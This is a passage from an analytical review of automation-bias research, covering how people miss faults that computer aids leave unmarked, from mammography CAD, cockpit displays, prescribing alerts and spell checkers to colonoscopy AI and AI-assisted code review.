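Radiologist 2 seems to have treated a missing box as a sign that there was no nodule. With boxes in use, this reader found six fewer nodules but also raised 16 fewer false alarms, and d′, calculated with the formulas above, did not fall (about 0.8 unaided and 1.1 with boxes). The other two radiologists found slightly more nodules and raised more false alarms. For each radiologist, detections and false alarms moved in the same direction, as they do when a threshold changes. This is only weak evidence, because there were just three readers and the order of sessions was fixed, but it shows how an average could hide one reader's heavy reliance on the software.

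The letter experiment shows that prompts can stop people from looking at unmarked targets. In mammography, a shift towards fewer recalls explains much of the loss in 2004, and the eye movements recorded since then do not show whether readers overlook unmarked cancers or dismiss them. A direct test would have the same people read cancers that the software missed, both with and without the software, and would sort their errors into Gommers and colleagues' three kinds. More search errors with the software would suggest that readers overlook the cancers, and more decision errors would suggest that they dismiss them. People certainly dismiss some faults after looking. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, radiologists abandoned a correct first decision in about a third of readings when altered advice appeared afterwards.

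### Is it rational to trust a missing mark?

Dismissing an unmarked finding is not necessarily a mistake. Alberdi and colleagues cite research on warning systems which suggests that ignoring a hazard because no alarm sounded can be cost-effective. Whether it is rational depends on how much a missing mark lowers the chance of cancer, which Bayes' rule gives:

**odds of cancer after seeing no mark = odds before × P(no mark | cancer) / P(no mark | no cancer)**

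In the British trial, each set of 60 mammograms had about 20 with cancer and about 40 healthy ones. The tool left no marks on one or two of those with cancer (roughly 7.5%) and on six to 11 of the healthy ones (roughly 20%). Jeremy Wolfe, in an editorial that Hall (2025) quotes, supposes that about 0.4% of women at a North American screening have cancer. At these rates, if 10,000 women were screened, the tool would leave no marks on the mammograms of about three of the 40 with cancer and about 2,000 of the 9,960 without it.

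| | With cancer | Without cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 40 | 9,960 | 4.0 per 1,000 |
| Some marks | 37 | 7,968 | 4.6 per 1,000 |
| No marks | 3 | 1,992 | 1.5 per 1,000 |

The presence of marks hardly changes the chance of cancer, but their absence cuts it by more than half.

Suppose a reader notices a faint shadow, thinks there is a 10% chance it is cancer, and recalls women when the chance is above 5%. The absence of marks on the mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.075/0.20, or 0.375. The chance of cancer falls from 10% to 4%, so on these assumptions the reader is right to dismiss the shadow and not recall the woman.

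The calculation assumes that the tool is as likely to mark this cancer as any other. But in the British trial, the tool correctly marked only about a quarter of the cancers that at least half of the unaided readers missed. If the shadow is a cancer of that kind, the tool has about a 75% chance of leaving it unmarked. Suppose that the tool also leaves 80% of equally faint but harmless shadows unmarked. The missing mark then multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.75/0.80, which lowers the chance only from 10% to 9.4%, so the reader should still recall the woman.

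A reader who uses the tool's average accuracy to judge a doubtful shadow counts the same evidence twice. The shadow's faintness has already made the reader less suspicious, and it is also probably why the tool didn't mark it. Trusting a missing mark can therefore be sensible for most mammograms but wrong for the few where the reader has a real doubt.

Low scores from newer AI are much more reassuring. In MASAI, radiologists found only 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women with scores of 1 to 7, compared with about 6 per 1,000 in the AI group as a whole. Even if they missed as many cancers as they found among the low-scoring women, the rate would still be only 0.4 per 1,000. Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, conclude that radiologists "can likely trust low-risk AI results" in annual screening (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). The cancers the AI missed in their study were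 often small.

Some radiologists may trust mammography AI too little. In Gommers and colleagues' study, the AI alone had an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for radiologists using it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes Wolfe as saying that the readers "could have had more faith in this AI".

Double counting remains a problem, though, because the cancers that newer software misses are still mostly ones that people find difficult. In Gommers' experiment on timing, unaided radiologists recalled about 80% of the cancers that the AI had scored high enough to mark, but only 27% of the rest.

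How much a reader should trust a missing mark also depends on whether the software still performs as it did when the reader came to trust it. Some of the readers in 2004 seemed unaware that the tool was missing a larger share of the cancers than before. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

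## Whether the same loss appears outside breast screening

Some of the loss in mammography could be specific to that work, where cancers are rare, many are faint, and a reader who dismisses a shadow may not learn for years whether it was harmless. People in other kinds of work might pay less attention to a missing mark. Experiments in flight monitoring, drug prescribing and proofreading allow a direct test, because people with and without an aid looked for the same faults and the aid missed some of them. Studies of baggage screening and bowel examinations mostly report totals, which can hide a loss on unmarked faults.

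### Gauges in a simulated cockpit

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aircraft. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a display that signalled these events and gave instructions for responding.

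The display handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the display could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the display missed 41% of the six events that the display did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Cancers missed by CAD are often hard to find, but these events were not, since the experimenters chose which ones the display would skip and the unaided students caught nearly all of them.

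The display still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They responded correctly to 11.2 more of the correctly announced events, but to 2.3 fewer of the six unannounced ones and about 3.9 fewer of the six with wrong instructions.

Overconfidence in the display does not explain the loss. Students relied on it even though they thought, on average, that it announced only 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to miss more. The experiment's main weakness is that its participants were students with ten minutes of practice. A gauge also returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked too late missed the event, whereas a radiologist can go back over an image.

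### Prescriptions with a missing alert

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and combinations of drugs. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 senior medical students nine patient histories, each with a list of drugs to prescribe. One drug on each list was clearly unsafe for that patient. The software flagged the unsafe drug in three histories and missed it in three others, and the students worked without alerts in the remaining three. The researchers randomly assigned the histories to these three groups. The students could look up any drug in a reference built into the software.

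Students caught 51% of the unsafe prescriptions without alerts, 92% when the software flagged them and 22% when it did not. Correct alerts therefore brought a gain of 41 percentage points and missing ones a loss of 29. At those rates, the software would reduce the number of missed errors as long as it flagged more than about 41% of them:

**40.8s > 28.7(1 − s), or s > 28.7/69.5 ≈ 0.41**

The loss may be due to false alerts as well as missing ones. Whenever the software missed the unsafe drug, it also put a false alert on a safe one, and in 64% of these cases the student left out the safe drug. Some students may have thought this dealt with the problem and stopped checking. In the cockpit experiment, students missed events when the display gave no announcement, so a loss can occur without a false alert, but false alerts could have made the loss in the drug study larger.

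Lyell and colleagues also tested whether a heavier workload made the loss worse. Some histories listed eight drugs instead of three, and in others the student had to stop and calculate a dose before continuing.

| Unsafe prescriptions missed | No alerts | Alert missing |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 45.8% | 79.2% |
| Short history with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% |
| Long history | 48.3% | 75.0% |

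The loss was significant in all three rows, and neither the extra length nor the interruption changed it significantly. But this was a weak test of workload, because students without alerts did not find the long histories significantly harder, and after an interruption they could see from the half-finished orders on the screen where they had stopped.

The students had little experience of prescribing. The researchers had told them that the alerts were "highly accurate", which was untrue because the software missed half of the errors, and had also told them always to check the drug reference. Lyell and colleagues say that other attempts to make people verify automated advice, including on-screen reminders and training about automation bias, have had little success.

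### Proofreading with a spelling and grammar checker

Proofreading is more like code review than the other tasks are. The reader works through text while the software marks some words and often suggests replacements, and a mistake may be a valid word in the wrong place.

In 2005, Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues published an experiment in which they asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that the checker marked, five that it left unmarked, and five correct passages that it marked as wrong. One of the unmarked errors was "role-out" for "roll-out", which the checker accepted because "role" is a word. The researchers divided the students at their median verbal score on a university admissions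 test.

The checker helped both groups with the errors it marked. Students with lower verbal scores improved more, and with the checker on they did as well on these errors as students with higher scores. Both groups also made correct passages worse by following false marks.

Students with higher scores did best on the unmarked errors when the checker was off. With it on, they left nearly twice as many of these errors in the letter and did no better than students with lower scores. The lower-scoring students also did somewhat worse with the checker on, but their drop was significantly smaller.

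The skilled readers lost more than the weaker ones. Galletta and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because they thought weaker readers would have more faith in unmarked text. They concluded that the skilled readers behaved as if they were lazy and stopped looking for errors that the software had missed.

There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. People who overlook most of the unmarked errors when working alone can't overlook many more with a checker. Skilled readers usually find those errors alone, so their detection rate could fall further even if both groups relaxed their search equally. The same applies to the finding that CAD hindered the more discriminating mammogram readers. Under either explanation, the people best able to catch what the checker missed lost their advantage when they used it.

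*Beware the spelling checker*, a newsletter item, gives figures for the 33 undergraduates in the research. Without the software, students with higher verbal scores made an average of five errors and those with lower scores made 12.3. With it, the averages were 16 and 17. The higher-scoring students' average more than tripled, but the figures don't separate unmarked errors from other kinds, so they can't be used to measure the loss.

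The checker, Word 2003, performed poorly. In an earlier test, it had detected only six of the 20 most common grammatical errors, and two of its six suggested corrections were wrong. In the experiment's letter, it marked half of the real errors, and half of its marks were false. Most people who write on a computer have seen such a checker make mistakes, but that familiarity did not protect these students from its errors.

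The experiment's main weakness is its small size. It used one letter with five unmarked errors, and dividing the 65 students by verbal score and by use of the checker leaves only about 16 in each group. The direction of the result is clearer than its magnitude, and another letter could give a different ratio.

### Weapons in baggage

Airport screeners look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of bags while software draws a red frame around anything suspicious. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students on bags that might contain a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid that was correct for 75% of the bags, and they could adjust its level of support or turn it off. The aid raised an alarm for every bag with a weapon, but sometimes framed a harmless object instead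 of the weapon.

Students were better at telling bags with weapons from bags without them when they had the aid, but professional screeners were not. Both results combine bags where the frame was in the right place with bags where it was in the wrong place, so a gain on the first kind could have offset a loss on the second.

The screeners agreed with the aid more often than the students did, which Chavaillaz and colleagues treat as a sign of greater reliance. But the aid was never wrong when it reported that a bag had no weapon, so a screener who ignored it and judged those bags well would also have agreed with it often.

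Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 professional baggage screeners. Their simulated software framed only suspected explosives and detected 75% of the bombs. Its false frames were all on bags with a gun or a knife elsewhere in them for one group, all on harmless bags for another, and on a mix of both for a third. Screeners missed more knives when the software framed the wrong part of the bag.

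All of these screeners had the software, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the knives they would have found unaided. The software looked only for explosives, so they had no reason to treat a missing frame as a sign that there was no knife. The extra misses more likely came from the stray frame, which may have distracted screeners or led them to clear the whole bag once they decided the frame was a false alarm. Huegli and colleagues suggest sending every bag with an alarm straight to a separate inspection, or giving screeners clearer instructions.

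They also cite an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which students missed most of the knives when the mark was in the wrong place. The knives may have been hard to find anyway, so this doesn't establish a loss without a detection rate for the same knives when students searched unaided.

### Polyps in the bowel

In CT colonography, a radiologist looks for polyps, growths that can become cancerous, in a computer reconstruction of the bowel. One way is to watch a simulated flight through it. Emma Helbren, Steve Halligan and colleagues showed 42 readers 15 of these flights, each with one polyp, and recorded their eye movements. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that readers identified the polyp in 87% of viewings when computer-aided detection (CAD) marked it and 74% when it did not. They also looked at marked polyps sooner, after a median of 0.48 seconds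 instead of 0.58.

The 74% comes from flights shown without CAD, so it is the baseline for the gain on marked polyps and doesn't measure what CAD users miss. The experiment included no polyps that CAD overlooked. Halligan told AuntMinnieEurope that readers who focus too much on the marks might miss unmarked polyps, especially because a polyp soon moves off the screen. He saw the results as a reason to be vigilant when using CAD, not to stop using it.

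In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2015), radiologists read CT colonography scans on which CAD could miss polyps. Ten radiologists who were new to CT colonography found 24.4% of all polyps with concurrent prompts, up from 15.4% unaided, and 16 experienced ones found 34.4%, up from 30.3%. The newcomers always read unaided first, so practice may account for some of their larger gain.

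The experienced radiologists also read the same scans with second-reader prompts and found 37.5% of the polyps. The marks were the same in both arrangements, so the extra three percentage points might come from unmarked polyps that readers overlooked when the prompts were visible from the start, or from looking twice. Separate results for marked and unmarked polyps would help distinguish these explanations.

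#### Live examinations

During a colonoscopy, AI can frame suspected polyps on the live camera picture of the bowel. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials found that AI increased this rate by 20% and reduced the share of adenomas that doctors missed by 55%. Most of the benefit came from finding very small growths. AI did not significantly change how often doctors found sessile serrated lesions, another type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

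A recent German trial found no benefit from using AI during colonoscopy. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients to examination with or without AI and analysed 914 of them. The ten examiners, who all had more than ten years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without it (p = 0.656). The average number of adenomas per patient was 0.58 with AI and 0.57 without it. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

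With AI, examiners found 193 adenomas smaller than 6 mm and 66 larger ones. Without it, they found 162 and 98. The frames may have drawn attention to small growths at the expense of larger ones, but the two groups also consisted of different patients, who may have had different polyps. The trial's results do not show whether the software left any of the larger adenomas unmarked.

The detection rate is also a poor measure of the loss, because an examination counts as a success once the doctor finds one adenoma, even if the doctor misses a second, unmarked one. As with mammograms, researchers could measure the loss by running the software on recordings of examinations from both groups.

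Using an aid for a long time might also make people worse at searching without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors in Poland found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline among 13 doctors in Norway. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

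| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was significant. Both studies compared different patients at different times, so neither settles whether using AI erodes skill. They also don't show how often doctors using AI missed polyps it left unmarked.

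### Accuracy, workload and skill

The loss also occurs outside mammography, and it varies as much within mammography as between kinds of work. The table compares two of the experiments above with three from earlier sections. It omits proofreading, where the skilled readers missed nearly twice as many unmarked errors with the checker on as with it off.

| Task | Share of faults the aid marked | Unmarked faults found without aid | Unmarked faults found with aid | Change (points) |
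|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight monitoring | 94% | 97% | 59% | −38 |
| Mammograms, Taib and colleagues | 65% | 71% | 39% | −32 |
| Prescribing | 50% | 51% | 22% | −29 |
| Finding a T among Ls in heavy noise | 75% | 81% | 56% | −25 |
| Mammograms, British trial | 75% | 43% | 41% | −2 |

Some results show no loss. Two of the three radiologists studied by Matsumoto and colleagues found slightly more of the unmarked nodules on chest X-rays when boxes were in use.

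The aid's accuracy doesn't explain these differences. The loss was largest with the most accurate aid in the table, but it was also large with prescribing software that missed half of the errors, and there was almost none in the British trial, which used an aid of middling accuracy. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which more accurate automation made people worse at noticing its failures. The experiments in the table can't test this, because none varied the aid's accuracy while keeping the task the same.

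The loss also appears without a heavy workload. The students in the cockpit experiment had several things to do at once, but the people who corrected the letter or prescribed drugs had only one main task and still missed more unmarked faults with the aid.

A more plausible explanation is that people lose most when finding a fault depends on routine effort that the aid seems to make unnecessary. Such effort is enough to see that a gauge is in the red, find an unsafe drug combination in a reference, or notice the mistake in "role-out". This explanation fits Drew and colleagues' letter experiments, where people missed more unmarked targets when the targets were hard to notice but not when they were hard to identify. It might also explain the small loss in the British trial, whose organisers told readers to examine the films as usual before turning to the prompts. But the tasks differ in many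 other ways, and no experiment has tested this explanation across them.

Skill has a clearer effect on how much people gain on marked faults than on how much they lose on unmarked ones. Less experienced people benefited more from the aids in baggage screening, CT colonography and the Norwegian colonoscopy study, probably because experts already find many of the marked faults without help. Only the proofreading experiment directly compared the losses of skilled and unskilled people, and the skilled people lost more. If experts gain little on marked faults and lose at least as much as beginners on unmarked ones, an aid has to mark a larger share of the faults to help experts than to help beginners.

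## Whether flags and comments narrow a code reviewer's attention

If the proofreading result also holds for code review, flags will do the most harm to skilled developers, whom a team relies on to catch what the machine missed. Two experiments with programmers come close to testing this. In one, developers who started from an AI's review found no more of the seeded faults than developers who worked alone. In the other, developers who saw an earlier reviewer's comment did not find significantly fewer bugs of other kinds. The researchers in the first experiment advise reviewers to read the AI's comments last, but those in the second see no reason to hide earlier comments.

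### Starting from an AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years' programming experience to review small programs such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The six programs each had a Java and a Python version and ranged from 75 to 528 lines. Developers read whole programs in an editor, whereas reviewers at work usually read a diff.

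The researchers seeded 48 issues in the 12 versions, between one and seven in each. Most made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it or leaving documentation that no longer matched it. The rest, 22% of the issues in Java and 36% in Python, were functional defects. In one, a function that should have converted numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16.

The researchers asked each developer to review three programs, each under a different condition. For one program, developers had only the code. For another, they also had a review by GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT Plus at the time. For the third, they had a review that listed every seeded issue. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was generated automatically. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments and add their own. Some did not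 finish all three reviews, so the researchers selected 24 reviews per condition, with the same programs in each.

| Per review | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
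| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews included an average of 42% of the seeded issues, and developers kept an average of 89% of all the issues in them. But the developers' final reviews contained a median of 50% of the seeded issues, the same as reviews by developers who started without a GPT-4 review. The AI-assisted reviews were longer, mostly because they included more minor issues. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the seeded issues, 1.8 for the other issues that unaided reviewers raised, and 1.6 for GPT-4's other issues.

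The differences in time and confidence were not significant, but there was no sign of the time saving teams hope for. Even developers with the complete review had to read each comment and check it against the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes.

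### How many unflagged issues the reviewers found

GPT-4 flagged 42% of the seeded issues, and the developers' reviews contained 50%. If the developers kept every correct flag, they added only eight percentage points themselves, or about 14% of the issues GPT-4 had missed. If they instead dropped correct flags at the overall rate of 11%, the flags supplied about 37 points and the developers added 13, or 22% of the issues GPT-4 had missed. The 14% estimate may be more accurate, because developers with the complete review hardly ever dropped a seeded issue. If the developers had kept every correct flag and found half of the unflagged issues, their reviews would have contained 71% of the seeded issues.

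Tufano and colleagues infer that the AI's comments biased the developers, who found hardly any issues beyond those it had flagged. Developers working without the comments found 50% of all the seeded issues, but the researchers did not report what share they found of the issues GPT-4 missed. Those issues may have been harder for people to find too.

The equal totals still put limits on the answer. Using the symbols from the start, with h_m and h_u for the shares of flagged and unflagged issues that people find unaided,

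**0.42·h_m + 0.58·h_u = 0.50**

so each possible value of h_m fixes h_u. The table compares h_u with the 14% to 22% that developers found when they had GPT-4's review.

| Flagged issues found unaided | Unflagged issues found unaided | Loss on unflagged issues with GPT-4's review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 28–36 points |
| 70% | 36% | 14–22 points |
| 89% | 22% | 0–8 points |

The first row assumes that the issues GPT-4 missed were no harder than the rest. The second has the same two-to-one ratio as the unaided readings in the British mammography trial. The loss can disappear in the third row, but only if unaided developers found the flagged issues about as reliably as developers who had a list of them. That could happen if GPT-4 named only the obvious issues. Otherwise, an unchanged total means that developers with the list found more of the flagged issues and fewer of the unflagged ones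 than unaided developers did.

The total may have changed, however. The calculation mixes a mean (42%) with medians (50%), and medians are crude here because a developer reviewing a program with two seeded issues can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers' regression on individual issues estimates that the odds of finding an issue with GPT-4's review were 1.0 times the odds without it, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 2.0. If unaided developers find 50% of the issues, developers with GPT-4's review could find anywhere from 33% to 66%. If they found about 60%, the loss in the middle row would disappear.

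Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that 24 reviews per condition may be too few and call for replications. Another team could remove some of the uncertainty without a new experiment, because the published data include GPT-4's reviews. That team could sort the seeded issues by whether GPT-4 named them and count how often the unaided developers found the issues in each group.

#### What newer models leave unflagged

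GPT-4 is also far behind the models that review code in late 2026. A model that named 80% of the seeded issues would raise the total well above 50% even if developers found no others, so the finding that AI reviews don't raise the total is probably out of date. The loss on unflagged issues would then matter less for the total, but a better model also changes which issues are left for people to find.

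*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests in which AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of five Python functions. When correct behaviour depended on the conventions of a specialised field, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% across functions. One function interpolated a rate by the wrong method. In all five runs of one test, the AI missed this error, commented on an assumption about sorting instead, and declared the implementation correct.

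A human reviewer of that function would see a flag in the wrong place and an explicit all-clear, and in the mammogram experiments both were associated with more missed cancers. Yet somebody who works in the field might spot the wrong method at once. Some bugs that AI misses may be easy for a reviewer with the right background, whereas the cancers that software misses tend to be hard for people too. In those cases h_u is high, and a reviewer who stops looking will miss more bugs that they would otherwise have caught.

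### Fewer lines, or the same lines twice

Tufano and colleagues also present evidence for narrowing in where developers placed their comments. Developers commented on 484 different lines across the 24 unaided reviews, 407 when given the complete review, and 371 when given GPT-4's review, which is 23% fewer than when unaided. On the Java program that converts numbers, three unaided developers raised eight issues in places where only one of them had commented. Three developers with GPT-4's review raised three such issues.

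These counts would have fallen somewhat even if developers had looked beyond the lines the AI pointed to, because everyone who reviewed a given program with GPT-4's help started from the same comments. If two developers kept the same seven comments, the lines they commented on count only once in the total, however widely each developer searched. In the average review, developers with GPT-4's help commented on about as many lines as unaided developers did. The counts therefore show that the aided reviews overlapped more, but not how much of the code each developer read. The researchers recorded what developers did in the editor but did not track their eyes.

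The overlap could still matter to a team that assigns two reviewers to each change. The second reviewer is useful mainly for finding what the first missed, and two reviewers who start with the same list will probably differ less in what they find.

The number of issues developers added themselves could also show narrowing. Developers given GPT-4's review added an average of 4.7 issues (11.8 minus the 7.1 they kept), while unaided developers raised 7.7. This comparison is unfair to the first group, who had no need to report issues already on the list. The complete review allows a fairer comparison because it listed only the seeded issues, an average of four per program. Developers given that review added 5.6 other issues. Unaided developers found about half of the four seeded issues, so roughly 5.7 of their 7.7 were other issues.

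By this rough count, developers who received four correct comments reported as many further issues as those who received none. Tufano and colleagues describe developers in both conditions as focusing on the locations they were given, but there is no sign in these averages that a short, accurate review made people stop looking. GPT-4's reviews were twice as long and less accurate. It is not known whether their length, their minor points or something else discouraged further search.

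### One comment from an earlier reviewer

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, directly measured how well reviewers detect unflagged bugs when they can see an earlier reviewer's comment. They expected a comment about one type of bug to lead people to find more bugs of that type and fewer of others, because of availability bias, the tendency to be swayed by whatever comes most easily to mind.

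Researchers recruited 85 developers online, most of whom programmed daily. Each developer reviewed one of two Java changes in a browser tool that looked like ordinary review software. Each change contained three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. The researchers randomly assigned developers to see either no comments or a single comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. They asked everyone to find as many bugs as possible and to ignore style and design.

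In the first change, the comment pointed out a null bug, in which the program crashes because a value it needs is missing. Reviewers seldom check for this in the values passed to a function, because they assume the calling code has already checked them. The bug of a different type made the program return a wrong result. In the second change, the comment pointed out a corner case, an unusual input that the code handles wrongly, and the bug of a different type was a null bug of a kind that reviewers normally look for.

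| Bug to be found | With the comment | Without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First change: comment on a null bug** | | | |
| The other null bug | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 | 12.19 (2.19–67.94) |
| The wrong-result bug | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 | 0.43 (0.09–2.00) |
| **Second change: comment on a corner case** | | | |
| The other corner case | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 | 1.77 (0.54–5.81) |
| The null bug | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 | 0.81 (0.25–2.64) |

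The only significant result was for null bugs. Developers who had read a comment about one null bug found the other in 62% of reviews, compared with 12% for those who had not. Several of those who missed it without the comment said they generally don't check for missing values. Spadini and colleagues found no significant drop in detection of the two bugs that differed in type from the one in the comment. They conclude that comments remind reviewers of things they would overlook and do not distract them from the rest.

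The comment named a kind of fault that developers could look for elsewhere, which a mark on a mammogram does not do, and so it raised detection of an unflagged bug. Across both changes, developers with a comment found 50 of a possible 86 unflagged bugs (58%), and the others found 40 of 84 (48%). Almost all of the difference comes from the overlooked null bug, so a comment about something reviewers already check might bring no such gain.

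#### How large a loss the figures allow

In both results on narrowing, developers found the bug of the other type less often when the review had a comment. Across both results, they found it in 27 of 43 reviews with a comment (63%) and 30 of 42 without one (71%). The difference is about nine percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 11.

The intervals for the separate bugs are wider still. Without a comment, 82% of developers found the wrong-result bug. The interval for that bug runs from an odds ratio of 0.09, which would lower the share to 30%, to 2.00, which would raise it to 90%. For the null bug in the second change, 64% found it without a comment, and the same calculation gives a range from 31% to 82%.

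Spadini and colleagues considered whether they had too few participants, but they argue that even if a much larger experiment with the same proportions reached significance, the effect would be trivial. That is hard to accept, because a drop from 71% to 63% would mean that reviewers shown a comment miss about one in eight of the bugs they would find without it. By comparison, the loss on unmarked cancers in the British mammography trial was only two percentage points.

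The researchers would have needed about 460 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point drop. They had 42 or 43 per group, and would have needed nearly 60 for the same chance of detecting even a 25-point drop, as large as the one in the experiment with hidden letters. The experiment therefore makes a very large loss unlikely but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

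### How the two results might fit together

The two experiments conflict less than the opposite recommendations suggest. A loss of 14 points on unflagged faults is the low end of the range in the middle row for GPT-4's reviews, and it lies well within Spadini and colleagues' interval. Both experiments are also compatible with no loss. If the true effects differ, there are several possible reasons.

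The amount of commentary may affect whether reviewers keep looking. A single comment is quick to read and unlikely to be mistaken for a full review. GPT-4 listed nearly nine issues per program in the form of a finished review, which could lead reviewers to think the search was over. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI review tool in industry, quotes a developer who feared colleagues might assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), an engineer whose code had been reviewed by an AI said of the AI, "so it found all the errors". These remarks show that some people treat an AI's review as complete, but not how often this makes reviewers miss something.

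Another possible reason is that the comment in Spadini and colleagues' experiment supposedly came from a colleague, while the comments in the other experiment came from an AI. *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that the source matters. In that study, 385 participants reviewed a change that included a proposed revision, labelled as a person's work for some and an AI's for others. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted correct revisions or rejected incorrect ones. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex.

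That experiment, however, concerns suggestions people can see. A label could leave their judgment of a comment unchanged and still affect what they conclude where there is no comment. People can expect an AI to have processed every line of a change, whereas a colleague who leaves one comment may have read only part of it.

The experiments also measured different things. Spadini and colleagues asked whether a comment on one type of bug hides another type, in changes that contained only functional bugs. Tufano and colleagues studied locations in the code, and most of their seeded issues affected maintenance. A comment could lead a reviewer to search the whole change for one kind of fault, or to search one function for all kinds. A reviewer searching the whole change would still look at every hunk and might notice an unrelated bug, while a reviewer studying one function might never reach the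 hunk that contains it. An experiment that varied the type and location of the comment separately could distinguish these two effects.

### Where reviewers look when code carries an AI label

Eye tracking could show whether comments keep reviewers from reading the rest of a change. The closest recent study used labels on code instead of review comments. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 software practitioners review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but in two of the files each participant saw one or two segments labelled as AI-generated. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given segment labelled and others saw it unlabelled.

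Participants looked at labelled code for longer. On one six-line segment, the label added about five seconds to an average of 15 seconds. On a 25-line segment, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made little difference on segments that people could check quickly. The distance participants' eyes jumped between fixations did not change. The researchers treat short jumps as a sign of close reading, so they conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

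This is good evidence that a machine-related mark can draw a reviewer's attention to part of a file. It is weaker evidence that the mark narrows attention, because the comparison covers only the seven segments that could carry a label. Participants may have spent the extra seconds at the expense of the rest of the file, or they may have spent longer on the whole review, which could last up to ten minutes. The files contained seeded faults to make the task realistic, but the researchers did not measure how many of them participants found.

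The label also included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used this instruction in their review. Some went back and forth between the instruction and the code to see whether they matched. Part of the extra time may therefore have gone to a useful check that was impossible without the label.

Khojah and colleagues mention an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when a change appeared to come from a machine. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from other research on labelling code as AI-written. In one experiment it describes, 28 students repaired AI-written code, and those who knew where the code came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. These findings cannot simply be applied to AI reviews,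 because labelling code as AI-written encourages suspicion of that code, while an AI review may encourage trust in whatever it leaves unmarked.

### Other tests of machine help in code review

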